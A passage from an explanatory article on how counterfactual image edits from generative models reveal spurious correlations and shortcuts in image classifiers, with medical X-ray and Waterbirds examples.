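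Real backgrounds may also be preferable to generated ones. Nauen and colleagues report that their method outperformed one that generates backgrounds from text prompts and prepared images more than 40 times as fast. They still needed an inpainting model to erase the original objects, and preparing all of ImageNet took about twice as long as training a mid-sized network on it.

Zhou, Wu and Ng (2023), in *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning*, avoid making pictures altogether. They alter the classifier's internal features h, the list of numbers from which it computes its answer. If a cow's features resemble those of camels, their method adds random shifts whose average is

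λ · α · μ_camel

where μ_camel is the average feature vector of the camel pictures, λ grows during training, and α is larger the more the cow resembles a camel to the classifier. The label stays "cow". Zhou and colleagues derive a loss that approximates the effect of infinitely many such shifts, so the method adds little computation. But the average camel has a hump as well as sand around it. Without a mask or a label for the background, nothing ensures that the shift changes only the sand.

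## Using altered images to find spurious correlations

An image translator that turns cows into camels but also turns grass into sand is a poor source of camel pictures. However, its output can show someone who hadn't looked at the backgrounds that they differ between the two sets of images. Researchers use altered images in this way to inspect datasets. With some changes, the same approach can test what a particular classifier relies on.

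### What separates two sets of X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many groups trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative X-rays often came from different places, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset. The positives came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from publications and websites, and the negatives from 112,120 X-rays taken at one US clinical centre. Classifiers trained on these data lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

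To see which differences a network could exploit, the researchers trained CycleGAN to translate between COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative chest X-rays. It changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also changed details that aren't medical evidence of COVID-19. It often added or removed annotations and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. It also lightened or darkened the image borders, whose brightness reflects the patient's position and the direction of the X-ray beam.

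The translator shows how the sets differ, but a given classifier may not use all of those differences. The classifiers assigned the translated X-rays to the new class, but the lungs and the markers had changed together, so either could have been responsible. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped only the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Going by the reported p-values, about four had a larger effect than the markers on the negative X-ray, and none did on the positive one. The test covers only one pair of X-rays, but the random swaps make it unlikely that pasting in an arbitrary patch would have had the same effect.

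A detail the translator leaves unchanged is weaker evidence than one it changes. CycleGAN has trouble changing shapes, so its output might not reveal a difference in the shape of an organ, even if a classifier relies on that difference.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) also compares two sets without using a classifier to guide the edits. Its model splits each picture's code into a part common to both sets and a part specific to one, then swaps the specific parts. On brain scans with and without tumours, a separate classifier assigned 91% of the altered pictures to the intended class. He and Gori argue that working without a guiding classifier makes the edits less sensitive to a classifier's biases, but it doesn't remove the biases of the data. Training penalises the model if a discriminator can tell from the common part which set a picture came from. In the cow and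 camel pictures, the background would reveal the set, so the model would tend to treat grass and sand as specific and swap them too.

### Edits guided by a classifier

To inspect a particular classifier, researchers search for a small, realistic change to a picture that flips its decision. The result is called a visual counterfactual explanation. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the usual search as

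minimise d(x, x̃), subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M

Here x is the original picture, x̃ is the altered one, and d is the distance between them. The classifier's score f is positive for the original, so a negative score means its decision has flipped. M is the set of realistic pictures, and a generative model keeps the search close to it. Without this restriction, the search tends to find faint noise that flips the decision but means nothing to a person.

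If a classifier identifies cows by the grass, replacing the pasture with sand may be the smallest realistic edit that changes its prediction to "camel". If it uses the animal's shape, changing the prediction requires altering the animal.

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether such edits reveal a known shortcut. By their image counts, they added a black dot to the centre of 78% of the chest X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of the healthy ones. They trained two classifiers on these X-rays, an ordinary one and one debiased with Group-DRO, a form of the worst-group training described earlier. For each classifier, they then trained a version of CycleGAN to make small changes to the X-rays that flipped the classifier's prediction.

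A separate detector d estimated the probability that a picture contained the dot, before and after each edit. The average absolute change, |d(x) − d(x̃)|, was 0.80 for the ordinary classifier and 0.12 for the debiased one. On a second dataset, in which pacemakers and other devices usually accompanied fluid around the lungs, the averages were 0.76 and 0.22. Standard measures, such as how much the picture and the classifier's prediction changed, were similar for both classifiers and would not have revealed this difference.

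The low scores for the debiased classifier are a little surprising, because CycleGAN's discriminators still compare the sick and healthy sets. Matching the opposite set exactly would add or remove the dot in at least 68% of the pictures, by the coupling bound. The parts of the objective that preserve the original must have outweighed the discriminators' effect, but might not in another setup.

### Adding or removing a suspected shortcut

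In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues reverse the procedure by altering the suspected shortcut and measuring how much the classifier's prediction changes. For example, they remove a pacemaker from an X-ray and check whether the classifier still diagnoses an enlarged heart.

Like SDEdit, their method adds noise to the picture and then removes it. At each denoising step, it passes its estimate of the clean picture to a second classifier, which detects pacemakers, and uses that classifier's gradient to gradually add or remove a pacemaker. In the later steps, a mask restores the areas where the estimate barely differs from the original. An earlier method, DiME, ran a whole denoising process at every step to obtain a clean picture. DiME took 12 hours to process 1,000 photographs of faces, while the new method took 46 minutes.

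To validate the test, the researchers trained classifiers on three versions of each dataset. The suspected shortcut appeared in 100%, 75% and 50% of positive cases, and in 0%, 25% and 50% of negative cases, respectively. The table gives the average size of the change in predicted probability after the edit.

| Label | Suspected shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
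| Pneumothorax | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The effect grew with the planted correlation on every dataset, but it wasn't zero at 50%, where the shortcut carries no information about the label. The 0.12 for pacemakers probably comes from other small changes in the picture. Averaging the changes in probability with their signs kept removes most of this. Removing pacemakers lowered the probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 in the 100% version and changed it by only 0.01 in the 50% version. Someone testing a hospital's classifier without such a comparison might mistake the 0.12 for a mild shortcut.

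The test can also miss a strong spurious correlation. The pneumothorax classifier trained on the 100% version had an AUC of 98% on data with the same correlation but only 65% on balanced data. Yet removing the drains lowered its predictions by just 0.04 on average. The edits may have left traces of the drains, or the classifier may have used something else that accompanies them.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their generator could alter the disease along with the shortcut. To reduce this risk, they trained the pacemaker detector only on patients with the disease, so that signs of disease would not help it recognise a pacemaker. Model Patching uses the same idea by translating only between subgroups of one class.

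### Showing the same edit to several classifiers

A pacemaker test requires someone to suspect pacemakers. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, check many attributes at once by feeding one classifier's counterfactuals to others. To lower the score of a base classifier f_b, they shift the picture's code z in an autoencoder with decoder D:

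z_λ = z − λ · ∂f_b(D(z))/∂z

They increase λ until the score has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise. They then pass the pictures from before and after the shift to another classifier, f₁, and calculate

relative change = [f₁(D(z_λ)) − f₁(D(z))] / [f_b(D(z_λ)) − f_b(D(z))]

Suppose the edit lowers a cow classifier's score from 0.9 to 0.3. If a grass detector's score falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the relative change is 1, which suggests that the cow classifier uses the grass. If the grass score stays at 0.8, the relative change is 0.

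To test the measure, the researchers biased a smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrow classifier. On an example face, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The measure detected the planted bias, but the size of the change doesn't show how much weight the classifier gives to eyebrows.

Correlations in the training labels didn't always predict the relative change. It was low for being male and having a big nose, which were strongly correlated in the labels, and high for pointy noses and smiles, which were only weakly correlated. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the classifier introduced the link between pointy noses and smiles, though the autoencoder could also have contributed to it.

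On Waterbirds, the relative change between a bird classifier and a water detector was 0.35 after ordinary training and 0.25 after Group-DRO, while the bird classifier's AUC rose from 69% to 92%. The remaining 0.25 is hard to interpret because the water detector also learned from Waterbirds and may respond partly to the birds. The paper warns that two classifiers can appear aligned because they share a shortcut.

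### What an explanation should satisfy

An edit can flip a classifier's prediction without showing what the classifier generally relies on. Bender and colleagues propose three requirements for counterfactual explanations. Fidelity means the edit reflects the classifier's broad behaviour and doesn't exploit a quirk of its weights. Understandability means the edit changes only a few recognisable features. Sufficiency means the explanation includes several different edits if several features matter.

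They measured fidelity by training a new network to imitate the classifier and checking whether the edits that flipped the classifier also flipped the imitation. In one experiment, they added a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that it correlated with smiling. DiME flipped the classifier in 88.5% of cases, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to the imitation. Weng and colleagues' fast method flipped it in 57.5% of cases, and 14.8% of those flips carried over. The new method, which searches using a smoother imitation of the classifier, flipped it in 94% of cases, and all of those flips carried over. It also blocks changes it has already made, so if the first edit removes a hat, the next must change something else.

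This fidelity test may favour the new method, since both the test and the method use an imitation of the classifier. A more practical test was to retrain the classifier on the edited pictures and measure its accuracy on data without the planted correlation. Retraining on the new method's edits removed 69.6% of the classifier's errors, compared with 37.8% for the next best method and 3.0% for DiME.

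Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, try to change one concept at a time. A large vision model such as CLIP turns the picture into a code z, and a dictionary supplies directions v_k in the space of codes, each ideally corresponding to one concept. An edit changes the amount c_k of one concept to a new value c′_k:

z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) · v_k

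A diffusion model then generates an image from the new code. Because the method involves no search, it made about 48 edits per second on simple artificial images, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 per second for three older methods.

The same procedure can rank the directions by how often they change a classifier's prediction. A flip counts only if the prediction changes for the finished picture and encoding that picture again confirms that the chosen concept moved the right way. The researchers planted a shortcut by selecting training pictures so that water jets helped distinguish fireboats from lifeboats. The water-jet direction ranked first, with 92 verified flips. Another direction had 309 flips predicted from the codes alone, but only four passed the full check.

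In ImageNet's unaltered freight car and passenger car classes, the method found a link to rail tracks that earlier work hadn't reported. This evidence is weaker, because the edits often rearranged the whole scene and sometimes left no car in it. The check tests whether the intended concept changed, but not whether everything else stayed the same. Retraining on these edits raised average accuracy across the combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. That fits a real but small shortcut, since the original classifier misclassified only two of the 45 test pictures with tracks.

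### Telling a classifier's shortcut from a generator's

Suppose an edit makes a classifier label a picture of a cow as "camel" by adding a hump and replacing the grass with sand. The sand could have appeared for different reasons, depending on both the classifier and the generative model that made the edit.

| | The generator can change the animal and background separately | The generator ties the animal to its background |
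|---|---|---|
| The classifier ignores the background | Neither model's bias: the sand is an accident of the editing | The generator's correlation: the sand came with the hump |
| The classifier uses the background | The classifier's shortcut: the search added sand to flip the answer | Both: either model could have caused the sand |

The edited picture may look the same in all four cases. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) acknowledges that a generator trained on biased data can be expected to produce biased counterfactuals. An unchanged background is also ambiguous, because if the generator can't draw a cow on sand, its edits won't show that the classifier would fail on one.

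A masked edit is the most direct control. Someone can replace the background and keep the animal's pixels, then do the reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier gives the following probabilities of "cow":

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Camel | 0.92 | 0.05 |

Changing only the background of the cow picture lowers the probability by 0.82, while changing only the animal lowers it by 0.05. This classifier relies on the background, regardless of the generator's own tendencies. Pérez-García and colleagues used masks in the same way, to remove a pneumothorax while keeping the chest drain. Pasting in irrelevant patches, as DeGrave and colleagues did, shows how much of an effect comes from the editing itself. The 25 real photographs of cows on sand provide another useful check because they involve no generator.

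Where masks don't help, as with an animal's shape and texture, researchers can look for the source of a spurious cue by replacing either the classifier or the generator and keeping the other. If sand still appears when the guiding classifier is known to ignore backgrounds, the generator is probably adding it. If the classifier stays the same and a second generator trained on different pictures also adds sand, the classifier is the more likely cause. But two generators trained on web photographs may share the same correlation, and the second may also be worse at the edit. For example, the autoencoder that Cohen and colleagues used for Waterbirds was trained on a broad collection of other photographs and had difficulty changing the birds' features.

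Researchers can distinguish all four cases by planting a correlation, because they control which models learn it. They could train one classifier and one generator on X-rays where a dot accompanies the disease, and another of each on X-rays where the dot appears at random. Pairing the unbiased classifier with the biased generator would show how often the method wrongly indicates that a classifier relies on the dot.

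Kumar and colleagues' experiment covers half of this design. Their generators always learned from X-rays with the planted correlation, and the dot score was 0.12 with the debiased classifier and 0.80 with the ordinary one. So the generator rarely changed the dot unless the classifier also used it. They didn't try a generator trained on X-rays with random dots, so it is unclear whether the ordinary classifier's shortcut would have been as visible if the generator hadn't learned the correlation too.
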